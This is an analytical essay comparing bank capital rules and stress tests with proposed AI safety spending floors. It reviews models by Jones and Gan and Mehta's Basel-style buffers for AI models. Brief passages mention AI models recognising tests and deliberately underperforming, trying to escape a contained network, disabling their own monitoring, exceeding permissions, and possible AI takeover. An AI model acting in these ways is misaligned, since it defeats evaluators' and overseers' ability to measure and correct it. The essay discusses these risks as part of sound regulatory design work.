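Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit holds more generally, and it doesn't. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon & Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed a function that meets their conditions but justifies spending up to 50% of the expected loss. With slightly looser conditions, the figure can approach 100%. For example, if each $1 billion spent prevents $1.1 billion of expected harm until none is left, society should spend $9.1 billion to prevent the whole $10 billion. Baryshnikov (2012) later proved that the 37% limit holds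 if each extra dollar removes no larger a proportion of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

AI safety work may well break that condition. A secure data centre with one unprotected entrance is of little use, so the last part of the project may remove more risk than all the earlier parts. The limit also sets a maximum, so it can't justify a minimum. The 37% is a share of the expected loss, so it is unrelated to a third of a research budget, though the two numbers are similar.

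### How much society should spend

*How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies similar reasoning to the whole American economy. People in the model divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. Spending reduces the risk exponentially, as in the example above, but part of the risk remains however much they spend.

Jones starts from the dollar values that American agencies place on a life to judge safety rules. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of GDP per person. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

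Jones calculates that society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. In this baseline, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction at the end of ten years, and future generations are given no weight. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The recommended spending falls to 8.3% of GDP if the risk is 0.5%, and rises to 29.5% if people care modestly about the generations after them.

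Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the main assumptions at random from wide ranges. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was small or hard to reduce.

Jones's baseline result is hard to reconcile with its own assumptions. After allowing for the ten-year wait, Jones values a life at about 120 years of consumption. Spending a year's GDP cuts the removable risk from 0.5% to 0.25%, which is worth 0.25% × 120 = 0.3 years of consumption, less than the spending costs. The recommended 15.8% of GDP a year adds up to 1.6 years of GDP over ten years, but Jones values eliminating all the removable risk at only 0.6. The calculation appears to measure lives in years of income and spending in ten-year periods, which makes the recommended share too high. The simulations use the same model.

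Large spending may still be justified, because a year's GDP might buy far more safety than Jones assumes. Eliminating the removable risk would be worth 60% of American GDP, or about $17 trillion. If $100 billion removed a tenth of that risk, the formula from the previous example would give a recommended spend of $2.8 trillion over the decade, or about 1% of GDP a year. This matches Jones's more cautious conclusion that spending at least 1% is worthwhile in most cases, but it depends on another guess about how effective the spending would be.

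Even if a drafter knew the correct share of GDP to spend on AI safety, they still wouldn't know what share to require from developers. One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion, 24 times the hypothetical developer's entire yearly budget. Jones ends by asking whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research. Such a tax would at least avoid tying the amount society needs to the budgets of a few companies.

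### Who should give up compute

Gan's model of compute allocation addresses the narrower question of who should give up compute when a developer does more safety research. It again starts with 50% of compute for capability research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety. The 5% is an assumption, though Gan notes that safety took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026.

The model covers the 18 months of development in the AI Futures Project's example. A regulator tries to minimize the probability of catastrophe within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received in those 18 months, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

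Moving compute to safety delays stronger models only if the compute comes from capability research rather than from customers. The delay gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each new level of capability. In the main comparison, a unit of compute moved to safety from capability research reduces the hazard 25% more than a unit taken from customers. But the delay also means that customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that will be freed when capability research ends.

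Where the extra safety compute should come from therefore depends on how much compute customers can use after that point. The break-even is 63.5% of the total. If customers can use all the freed chips, which would give them 95%, it's better to take the extra safety compute from them now. If they can't use more than their original 45%, some of it should come from capability research too.

Other assumptions can reverse the answer. It becomes better to take compute from capability research than from customers, however much customers can use, if research starts with more than 64% of compute or if the regulator is willing to cut customers' services by more than about 30%. The same is true if customers' benefit from extra compute tails off faster than Gan assumes. In the accounts mentioned earlier, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, which is a reason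 to slow capability research. But that figure includes free users and the company's internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%.

With the limit of 11.5%, the best constant plan that takes compute only from customers raises safety's share of compute to 14.8% and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. Changing the share over time lowers the probability to 51% for the same loss of services. Under that plan, safety starts with more than a third of compute and is back at 5% halfway through the growth in capability.

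The next table shows the probability of catastrophe for larger sacrifices, if customers can use all the freed chips.

| Services customers may lose | Constant shares, customers pay | Changing shares, customers pay | Changing shares, research may also be cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 57.7% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| 34.5% | 40.9% | 36.0% | 33.9% |
| 69.1% | 31.2% | 30.0% | 21.1% |

In this model, a larger sacrifice always increases safety, so the model doesn't determine the right level until someone decides how much customers should lose. If customers bore the entire burden of a 25% safety floor, they would lose about 25% of their services.

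All these probabilities depend on assumed risks. Gan takes both the 75% starting risk and a 40% figure from the AI Futures Project, and sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. If the starting risk is 25% and a pause has a proportional effect, the same kind of plan lowers it to 14%. In both cases the plan cuts the total hazard by about half. This reduction follows from Gan's assumptions about safety research, so it isn't evidence that such research works.

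The timing result is more useful to a drafter because it conflicts with the usual proposals. The AI Futures Project and ptd would both raise the share over time. Gan's plan starts high and falls, because early knowledge protects against everything that comes later, and because customers lose less when compute is taken from them early, while models are weaker. This could change if safety research were much more productive on stronger models. In Gan's formula, productivity would have to more than triple over the 18 months for safety's share to rise relative to customers'.

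### Where the proposed percentages come from

None of the proposed floors comes from a calculation of the kind above. Bengio and colleagues justify one third by comparing it with what companies spend on capabilities, and point out how little AI research concerns safety. Parity is a reasonable sign of seriousness, but society doesn't try to spend as much on brakes as on engines, and two activities can deserve equal money only by coincidence.

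OpenAI gave no calculation for its pledge of 20% of compute. Anderljung and Korinek suggested 20% as a voluntary promise, not as the right legal minimum.

The AI Futures Project offers 25% as an example. Since that share and the 70% minimum for customers leave only 5% for capability research, the 25% figure partly reflects how far the project wants to slow capabilities. The project would start the requirement at around 5% because little would be lost if companies misused the whole share. That reason is clearer, and regulators can assess it without knowing how well safety research works.

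Dean and Larsen instead choose a limit on capability research by how much delay it would produce. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to prepare something more durable. The estimate may be wrong, but it ties the percentage to a result that others can check and dispute.

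The forum post by ptd makes the most explicit argument for a specific number. ptd reports a low-end estimate that safety accounts for 20% to 30% of the capital cost of nuclear plants, and takes the midpoint of 25%. To decide when the floor should apply, ptd compares the $700 billion cost of the Chernobyl disaster with the $3 billion to $6 billion cost of a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, arguably the most damaging AI attack so far. The strongest public model at the time scored 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If danger doubles with every 5 points, as ptd assumes, it reaches the scale of Chernobyl at a score between 203 and 208, close to the proposed trigger of 205.

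ptd admits that the doubling assumption is heavily simplified and inaccurate. The nuclear comparison has a deeper problem. Nuclear regulators require plants to have cooling systems, containment buildings and other protections, and 20% to 30% is what those protections turn out to cost. Spending the same share on AI safety wouldn't provide equivalent protections, because nobody yet knows how to build them. The shares also have different denominators, since one is measured against the cost of building a plant and the other against a developer's compute.

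ptd doesn't claim that 25% is enough. The post defends it as a middle-ground demand that companies might accept and that could set a precedent for stricter rules. As a political argument this may be sound, but it would support 20% or 30% equally well.

### The case for a rough number

A floor may still be justified despite the weak derivation of its level, because without a floor developers set the level themselves. Gan reports a figure of 6% for Anthropic's research compute, but there is no better reason to think 6% is the right level for society than to think 25% is. The hypothetical developer that pays for only a tenth of the damage would spend nothing on safety.

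A rough spending requirement may also work nearly as well as the best one. For the earlier accident with an expected harm of $10 billion, the law might require $2 billion of safety spending, a third of the hypothetical developer's research budget. The table shows the total cost to society (spending plus expected harm) in billions of dollars.

| Effectiveness a | Spend nothing | Spend $2 billion | Spend the best amount |
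|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 3.4 | 3.3 |

At worst the requirement wastes $2 billion, and it saves much more if safety work is effective. If the damage were ten times as large and a were 0.5, spending $2 billion would lower the total cost from $100 billion to $39 billion, but spending the best amount would lower it to $10 billion. A rough floor is therefore easier to defend as a minimum than as the amount a developer ought to spend.

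Gan finds something similar when a regulator must choose constant compute shares before knowing how safety research works. At the 11.5% limit, choosing without this knowledge raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points compared with the best informed choice, provided that safety work doesn't also advance capabilities. If it does, the increase can reach 5.9 points when customers can use all the freed chips. In that model, the regulator gains more from learning whether safety research speeds up capabilities than from learning how productive it is.

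A single percentage is also easy to explain to legislators, and a company can't lower its requirement by commissioning a more optimistic risk estimate. The Basel Committee adopted its 8% ratio long before it had the 99.9% formula, and added stricter requirements after the 2008 crisis showed that banks needed more capital. A drafter who expects to revise an AI floor in the same way could write a review date into the law and require developers to report how their safety research affects capabilities, so that the next percentage can be based on better evidence.

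## Test whether the requirement is enough

After choosing a percentage, a regulator needs to know whether that percentage would be enough in bad times. Bank supervisors check this with a stress test, which calculates what a bank's capital would be after a specified bad scenario. In the United States, the result also helps set each large bank's capital requirement, so the test can correct a requirement that is too low.

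### From a recession to a requirement

The Federal Reserve (2026) tested 32 large banks this year against a hypothetical recession in which unemployment peaked at 10%, house prices fell by 30% and commercial property prices fell by 39%. The Fed used models to project each bank's earnings and losses over nine quarters. It then found the lowest capital ratio each bank reached, counting only common equity tier 1, the narrowest kind of capital.

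According to the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026), the banks together would lose 9.0% of their company loans and 1.5% of their ordinary mortgages. Before subtracting those losses, they would earn an amount equal to 3% of their assets over the nine quarters.

The example bank can go through the same recession. Suppose it now has equity of 7.2 and debts of 92.8, which gives it a capital ratio of 12% on its risk-weighted assets of 60. At the average rates, it earns 3.0, loses 4.5 on its company loans of 50 and loses 0.3 on its mortgages of 20:

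equity after the recession = 7.2 + 3.0 − 4.5 − 0.3 = 5.4.

If the bank replaces the bad loans with new ones, its risk-weighted assets stay at 60 and its ratio falls to 9%. This calculation leaves out taxes and treats the nine quarters as one, whereas the Fed follows the bank quarter by quarter.

The fall of 3 percentage points becomes the main part of the bank's stress capital buffer. The Fed adds a year of planned dividends, because a bank may keep paying its shareholders for a while after trouble starts. If those dividends are worth 0.5 points,

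buffer = (12% − 9%) + 0.5% = 3.5%,

and

requirement = 4.5% minimum + 3.5% buffer = 8%.

A bank that entered the recession with exactly 8% would lose 3 points, pay out 0.5 and end at the 4.5% minimum. The example bank has 4 points to spare. The Fed projected losses of 17.1% on credit card loans, so a bank with more of them would probably need a bigger buffer. Every large bank must have a buffer of at least 2.5%, and the very largest must also meet a surcharge.

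### The 2026 results and the new rules

All 32 banks stayed above the minimum. They would lose $708 billion in the scenario but earn $719 billion before counting losses, so together they would roughly break even over the nine quarters. Their combined capital ratio would still drop from 12.8% to 11.2% before recovering to 12.7%, because most of the losses come before the income that makes up for them. Seventeen of the banks would lose money over the period, and First Citizens' ratio would fall the lowest, from 11.2% to 6.7%.

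The combined fall of 1.6 points was the smallest since 2020. The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test as higher rate assumptions* (2026) attributes this to the scenario's interest rates, which fell less than in the previous test, and not to better loans. The Federal Reserve's *Accessibility Tables* (2026) attribute 0.5 points of improvement over 2025 to higher interest income, which the Fed puts down to both the interest rates and the banks' recent earnings. Projected loan losses grew, so a bank can do better in a stress test while its loans become riskier.

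The results didn't change any bank's requirement, because the Fed had decided in February to leave the buffers unchanged until 2027, when it will use models revised after public comment. Fed governor Barr voted against the decision. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026), he wanted the buffers to be based on the banks' latest risks and argued that putting the models out for public comment makes the tests stagnate.

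The Fed made the public consultation permanent in September. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the board voted 6–1 to invite comments every year on the scenarios and models and to average each bank's results over two years. The averaging starts in 2028, according to *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍) on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

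Banking groups, which sued the Fed in December 2024 to get more say, argue that openness makes the test more accurate and helps banks plan. Averaging makes planning easier but delays the response to new risks. If the example bank's projected fall grew from 3 points to 5 in one year, its buffer would at first reflect a fall of only 4.

Barr cast the only vote against these changes too. American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* describes an alternative Barr favours, in which the Fed would raise the minimum requirements and stop using the tests to set binding ones. Supervisors could then freely change a scenario to look for weaknesses, because no bank's dividends would depend on the scenario.

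### Why banks may use the buffer

A bank may draw on its stress capital buffer if it limits its payouts, as with the Basel conservation buffer. If the example bank's ratio drops to 7%, it has 2.5 points of its 3.5-point buffer left, and American rules let it pay out at most 40% of its recent earnings. The limit drops to 20% once half the buffer is gone, and to zero once three-quarters is gone.

The 4.5% minimum is stricter. A deposit-taking bank that falls below it must give regulators a plan for restoring its capital, and needs their permission to open branches or buy other companies. If its tangible equity falls to 2% of its total assets, regulators must normally close it or take it over within 90 days.

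The economist Charles Goodhart illustrated the need for a usable buffer with a story about a traveller who arrives at a railway station late at night and sees a taxi. The driver refuses to take him because a local rule requires one taxi to be waiting at the station at all times. Capital that a bank may never use is equally unhelpful. If regulators punished any dip below 8% as severely as a dip below 4.5%, the example bank would have to cut lending in a recession to protect its ratio, which would make the recession worse.

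Banks may still be reluctant to use their buffers, since a cut in dividends can alarm investors, but the capital is there if they need it. A safety spending floor creates no such reserve, so a developer that cuts safety spending from 25% to 20% in a difficult year has done less safety work.

A drafter could still copy the gradual penalties. For example, a developer slightly below the floor might have to stop adding chips to capability research until it caught up, and one far below might have to stop training new models. A developer whose chips arrived late would then not be treated like one that refused to comply.

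### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are two American companies that buy mortgages from lenders or guarantee them. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans. Congress had created a supervisor for them in 1992, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to base their capital requirement on a stress test. The companies needed enough capital to survive ten years of severe stress from mortgage defaults and interest rates, plus another 30% to cover management and operational failures.

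OFHEO took almost a decade to build the test, which came into force in 2002. Both companies passed it comfortably in all 24 quarters of its use. In September 2008, just over two months after the last of those quarters, the government declared them insolvent and took control. They eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) reconstructed the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had fitted its model to mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it, although lending practices changed. During the crisis, four to five times as many borrowers defaulted as the model predicted.

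Frame and colleagues then calculated how the test would have worked if OFHEO had kept its model up to date. The next table shows the losses that each version projected in the third quarter of 2008, when the companies failed. The law required capital of at least $450 for every $100,000 of guaranteed mortgages.

| Version of the model | Projected loss per $100,000 of mortgages | When the loss first exceeded $450 |
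|---|---|---|
| As OFHEO left it | $510 | Third quarter of 2008 |
| Updated every quarter | $1,700 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Updated, with credit scores and loan documentation added | $3,700 | Near the end of 2007 |

The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO used the path of house prices in four southern states after 1984, where prices fell 11% from peak to trough. In the real crisis, national prices fell by almost 18%. OFHEO's scenario also had prices rising by 2% over the first ten quarters, when new mortgages are most likely to default. With the real path of prices and the best version of the model, the test would have projected a loss of $670 per $100,000 in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the rescue.

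Frame and colleagues don't blame OFHEO for failing to foresee the size of the crash, which surprised nearly everyone. They point out that protecting the companies against every imaginable scenario might have cost more than it was worth. They are more critical of the early rise in prices and of OFHEO's failure to update the model.

Updating the test would not have fixed everything. Even the best version implied that if the same crash had come two years earlier, the companies could have survived it with no capital at all, which Frame and colleagues find implausible. The test counted only loans the companies already had, but more than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. OFHEO had left out future loans because it would have had to guess how many there would be and how risky they would be. A test of an AI developer's current models would have the same gap if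 the developer was about to train a much more capable one.

OFHEO never updated its model, partly because Congress required a test specific enough for anyone to apply. OFHEO published every equation and parameter, and any important change would have needed a new round of rule-making. The companies could work out their own requirements in advance, which gave them little reason to look for risks the model missed. Frame and colleagues conclude that full disclosure turned the test into a compliance exercise. The companies also spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, which made meaningful changes even harder.

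This history supports Barr's worry about public comment on the Fed's models. The parallel isn't exact, because the Fed writes a new scenario every year and commenters may find mistakes that its staff missed. But if the Fed has to hold a long consultation before every improvement to a model, it will be tempted to make fewer improvements.

A bank with enough capital on paper can also fail because it can't borrow, which the test doesn't measure. In July 2011, the European Banking Authority projected that the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia would have a core tier 1 ratio of 10.4% after a severe recession, more than twice the 5% pass mark. Three months later, Dexia could no longer borrow enough to keep going. It depended heavily on short-term loans and held a lot of southern European government debt, which frightened its lenders. Belgium bought Dexia's Belgian retail bank for €4 billion, and Belgium,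 France and Luxembourg agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of Dexia's borrowing.

### What a regulator could test at an AI developer

A regulator can't run this kind of stress test on a safety spending floor. The hypothetical developer has already spent its $2 billion, so there is no balance to subtract a $3 billion loss from.

The regulator can instead test whether the developer's safeguards work. It could give skilled attackers two weeks to get a model to help with a cyberattack, or put the model in a copy of a company's network and watch whether it tries to get out. Some developers already run such tests themselves, and OpenAI now continually tests its containment.

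A rule that developers must pass these tests is a performance standard, with the limits that Volkswagen's emissions software exposed. Passing depends on whether a developer's safeguards hold, regardless of its spending, so a developer that spends 5% of its compute on safety could pass while one that spends 40% fails.

A regulator could raise the spending floor for a developer that fails a test, much as a bad stress test result raises a bank's buffer, but it would be hard to know how much to raise it. If a bank's capital ratio falls by one more point in the stress scenario, one more point of capital fills the gap exactly. But suppose attackers get past a developer's safeguards in 12 attempts out of 100. Nobody can calculate whether another 5% of compute would reduce that to 2 or leave it at 12. It would make more sense to restrict the model until the safeguards work, and let the developer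 decide how much to spend on fixing them.

Another problem with AI tests is that some models can recognise a test and deliberately do worse on it than they could. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities may therefore mean that the model lacks those abilities or that it deliberately underperformed. Bank tests don't have this problem, because a supervisor's calculation doesn't change how likely a borrower is to repay.

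### Mehta's buffers for AI models

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to adapt Basel III to AI. It covers models that developers use internally, which are often more capable and less regulated than public ones. Its buffers are mainly restrictions and extra checks, such as cutting a model off from networks or ordering an independent audit, and three measures determine how strict they are. The buffers include no fund that could pay for damage.

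Effective compute-at-risk estimates how much a model could affect if it went wrong:

compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach.

Autonomy and reach are scores between 0 and 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry. A model scores high on autonomy if it can use many tools and work alone for a long time, and high on reach if many people or other systems depend on it.

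Cumulative red-team hours measure how much experts have attacked the model to find its weak points:

red-team hours = the sum, over all testers, of hours × independence × access.

Outside testers count for more than the developer's own staff, and testers who can examine the model's inner workings count for more than those who can only send it questions.

The alignment robustness score, also between 0 and 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar situations. It covers whether the model keeps refusing dangerous requests, follows its rules and uses its tools with restraint.

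Mehta works through an imaginary Model X, which about 400 researchers use at one company. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. It scores 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach, so its compute at risk is about 3.2 × 10²⁵. But the company has disclosed only part of what the model can do, and the true scores could be as high as 0.85 and 0.25. Mehta uses these higher values, which raise the compute at risk to 6.4 × 10²⁵ and put Model X in the strictest tier (5 × 10²⁵ and above). Model X might have stayed out of that tier if the company had disclosed more.

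Testers have spent 1,680 hours on Model X, but most of those hours count for little.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own red team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours and a robustness score of 0.75. Model X has 588 hours and a score of 0.62, mainly because it becomes less reliable on long tasks in unfamiliar conditions. The company must therefore restrict the model's network access and stop it from writing to the system that feeds the company's products until an independent audit is finished. The company also may not give the model more users or tools, and must pay for more independent testing. Mehta stresses that all these thresholds are illustrative.

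### Inputs and results in the proposal

Compute at risk measures the size of the danger, so it plays the same role as risk-weighted assets in a capital ratio. It is neither a safety input, like red-team hours, nor a safety result, like the robustness score.

The hours requirement is in effect a small spending floor and has the same weakness. The company is 412 weighted hours short. It could close the gap with 412 hours from fully independent testers with full access, or with 1,373 more hours from its own staff. Either way, it would meet the requirement even if the testers found nothing, or found a serious flaw that the company didn't fix. Mehta accepts that a heavily tested model isn't always safer, but argues that an untested one is more uncertain. This is a fair reason to require testing, though it doesn't justify 1,000 hours in particular. Mehta also wants to discount hours that repeat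 earlier tests, which would help.

The robustness score comes closer to measuring what the public cares about. But if it averages over a thousand tasks, a single case in which a model disables its own monitoring will hardly change it. A drafter could add a list of failures, any one of which would mean the requirement isn't met, regardless of the average.

Mehta scores autonomy and reach against the leading systems in the industry, so a model's compute at risk can fall without the model becoming any safer. If a rival built a system twice as autonomous, Model X's highest plausible autonomy score would fall from 0.85 to 0.43. Its compute at risk would drop to about 3.2 × 10²⁵, and it would leave the strictest tier. A safety rule would do better to measure against a fixed standard, or to lower the thresholds whenever the leading systems advance, although Mehta sees an advantage in a scale that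 moves with the industry.

### How the proposal could fail

Mehta lists seven ways the scheme could go wrong. Developers might capture the regulator, governments might abuse the information they collect, small companies might be unable to afford compliance, some countries might stay out, and research might slow down or be done in secret. Developers might also rush to pass a capability milestone before stricter rules apply, or improve their scores without reducing the danger.

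Mehta considers the gaming of scores the most important structural weakness. The remedies include scoring autonomy and reach from standard tables, publishing the developer's own score beside the standard one, and using outside audits. These should make compute at risk harder to understate. They would help less with the robustness score, which Mehta would calculate from a standing set of tests, because a developer that knew the tests could train its models to pass them. OFHEO's experience suggests that a regulator should publish the dangers it tests for but keep the tasks secret and replace them often.

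Mehta would base the buffers on recent trends instead of a single threshold, to discourage developers from rushing past a milestone. A measure of the recent past can react too late, and OFHEO's was an extreme case. Mehta would therefore look back only weeks or a few quarters, and tighten controls immediately if a model crosses a danger threshold that the regulator has announced in advance. This seems a sensible fix if the test for the threshold is reliable.

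The political dangers are harder to prevent through design. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac show how a few powerful companies can discourage a supervisor from changing its test. Mehta also worries that a government could use safety reports to spy on developers or punish ones it dislikes. Suggested protections include legal limits on how officials use the data, a mixed oversight board, and an expiry date that ends the scheme unless legislators renew it. Mehta says these reduce the risk but don't remove it.

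Mehta also explains where the comparison with banks fails. An AI model's abilities don't appear on a balance sheet that an accountant can check, and no market continuously prices a developer's risk. AI can change within weeks, whereas credit cycles take years. A central bank can lend to banks in a panic, but nobody could do anything comparable after a dangerous model had spread. A critic could therefore say that ratios and tiers would falsely reassure people by making AI regulation look rigorous when it isn't. Mehta replies that the three measures are a starting point, to be corrected through trials.

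In the planned trials, a regulator and developers would act out emergencies such as the theft of a model and time their responses. This would test the emergency plans, but it wouldn't show whether models that score 0.75 for robustness cause less harm than models that score 0.62. To find that out, the regulator would have to record each model's scores before the developer started using it and compare them with the incidents that followed, as Frame and colleagues compared OFHEO's predictions with real defaults. Some borrowers default every quarter, so anyone who checks a mortgage model can find its errors fairly soon. The same check could work for frequent AI incidents, such as agents exceeding their permissions, but it can't show whether a high score protects against a catastrophe that has never happened.

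## Check that the reported ratio means what it says

A bank stress test starts from the bank's reported figures, and a regulator enforcing a safety spending floor would start from the share the developer reported. These reported numbers can improve while risk stays the same. Suppose the example bank's own model now rates its company loans as 15% less risky. Its risk-weighted assets fall from 60 to 52.5 and its capital ratio rises from 10% to 11.4%, although its loans and its equity of 6 haven't changed.

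Economists can measure how often banks understate risk because they can compare the reports with the losses that followed.

### German banks' estimates of default

In the Basel Committee's formula for credit risk, a lower estimated probability of default reduces the capital a bank must hold. In the earlier example of company loans of 100, a bank that estimates the probability at 1% needs about 5.9 of capital. If it reports 0.75% instead, it needs about 5.1.

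*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tested whether banks shaded their estimates in this way. Germany began to let banks use their own models in 2007. Large banks switched one group of loans at a time, because supervisors had to approve each model and often waited for more data. For several years, therefore, two large banks could lend to the same company and both estimate its chance of defaulting within a year, while only one of them used its estimate to set its capital requirement.

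For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that didn't. For a typical borrower, the lower estimates cut the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. Behn and colleagues also found that if banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

Honest mistakes could explain some of the gap, but the banks charged at least as much interest on the loans they reported as safer, so they seem to have known about the risk when they set their rates. Banks that were short of capital or relied heavily on lending had the most to gain from low risk estimates, and they reported lower estimates than other banks did, even for the same borrower in the same period.

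When a bank moved an existing loan to the new system, its estimate of the loan's default risk didn't change significantly, so the banks don't appear to have lowered the numbers on their old loans. But for loans made in the year after the reform, the estimates fell short of actual default rates in 2010 by about 1 percentage point more than for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

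The same could happen to figures on AI safety. By one estimate, safety took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026, when the company had no legal minimum to meet. If a law required 25%, the company would have a reason to count borderline projects as safety, so the reported share could rise more than the safety work itself.

### Trading losses that exceeded the forecast

Banks also use models to report the risk of the securities they trade. Each bank estimates its value-at-risk, the loss that its trading portfolio should exceed on only one day in 100. Supervisors count the days when the actual loss is larger, which are called exceptions. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate model should produce about 0.63 exceptions a quarter on average, however risky the portfolio is.

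Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly observations from large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions per quarter, close to what accurate models would produce. But the average was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, when markets were in crisis.

They then compared each bank with itself over time, adjusting for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower, a sizeable difference, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. The link was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, so the reports were least informative when supervisors most needed them.

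Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the Basel rules to separate deliberate under-reporting from the possibility that a bank's model might simply get worse after a bad quarter. A bank with up to four exceptions in a year is in the green zone. A bank with five to nine is in the yellow zone, where it pays extra compliance costs and needs more capital. Once a bank enters the yellow zone, it has already incurred much of the penalty, so it has less to lose from further exceptions. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just below it. The quality of a bank's model is unlikely to drop that sharply at the fifth exception.

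The higher multiplier for banks that underreport their risk can be too small a penalty to deter them. The basic capital requirement is three times value-at-risk, rising to four times for a bank with ten or more exceptions in a year. Suppose an accurate model would give a value-at-risk of 15, but a bank reports 10. Its requirement falls from 45 to 30. If losses follow a normal curve, the bank will have about 15 exceptions in a year instead of the expected two or three, and the multiplier will rise to four. Its requirement will then be 40, still less than the 45 required if it had reported accurately. Supervisors can also order the bank to repair its model.

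A bank can report less risk without breaking any rule. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that reported risk varies systematically with the simulation method a bank chooses, the holding period it assumes and the amount of past data it uses. Banks with little equity tended to choose less conservative methods. An AI developer would have similar discretion over how much of a shared project's cost to count as safety spending.

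### Lehman Brothers and Silicon Valley Bank

Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, reported a tier 1 capital ratio of about 11% a few days before it filed for bankruptcy in September 2008. Anton Valukas, the court-appointed examiner, later showed how Lehman had also made a simpler measure, the ratio of its assets to its equity, look better than it was.

Banks often borrow overnight by handing over securities and promising to buy them back, an arrangement called a repo. The securities normally stay on the bank's balance sheet because it will soon have them again. Lehman used a version it called Repo 105, in which it handed over securities worth at least 105% of the cash it received. This let it treat the deal as a sale under the accounting rules of the time. It used the cash to repay other debts just before the end of the quarter, then borrowed again a few days later to buy the securities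 back.

Valukas found that the deals removed about $50 billion from Lehman's balance sheet at the end of the second quarter of 2008. Lehman reported net assets of 12.1 times its equity, but the figure would have been 13.9 without the deals. They made the bank look as if it was reducing its debts faster than it was, though they didn't cause all of its troubles.

Silicon Valley Bank's reported ratio was healthy for a different reason. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure describes how the bank put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds when interest rates were low. The bonds lost market value when rates rose, but at the end of 2022 the bank's parent company still reported common equity of about 12% of risk-weighted assets, far above the 7% that covers the minimum and the conservation buffer.

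The parent also had about $15 billion of losses on bonds it said it would hold to maturity. The rules let it value those bonds at roughly what it had paid and leave losses on its other bonds out of regulatory capital. Admati and Hellwig pointed out that the bank had no equity left once those losses were included. In March 2023 it sold some bonds at a loss, and depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a day.

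Many other banks made the same accounting choice. *Book Value Risk Management of Banks* (2024) reports that American banks reclassified $1 trillion of securities in 2022, which reduced the effect of rising rates on their reported capital. Reclassifying a bond changes where its losses appear in the accounts, but it doesn't pay the bank when rates rise, as a hedge does. Banks used derivatives to hedge the interest rate risk on only 6% of the industry's assets, and even heavy users left most of their assets unhedged.

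### Backstops and their blind spots

Regulators have two main checks against optimistic risk weights. Basel rules require a leverage ratio of at least 3%, and risk-weighted assets calculated with banks' own models must be at least 72.5% of the figure under the standardised approach.

The table applies four changes, each separately, to the example bank, which starts with a capital ratio of 10% and a simple leverage ratio of 6%. The bank's bonds have a risk weight of zero.

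| Change | Capital ratio | Leverage ratio | What really happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model rates company loans 15% safer | 11.4% | 6.0% | Nothing |
| Bank sells its bonds and lends the 30 to companies | 6.7% | 6.0% | Risk rises |
| Bank removes the bonds for one day and repays debts of 30 | 10.0% | 8.6% | Nothing lasting |
| Bonds lose 6 in value but stay in the accounts at cost | 10.0% | 6.0% | Equity is gone |

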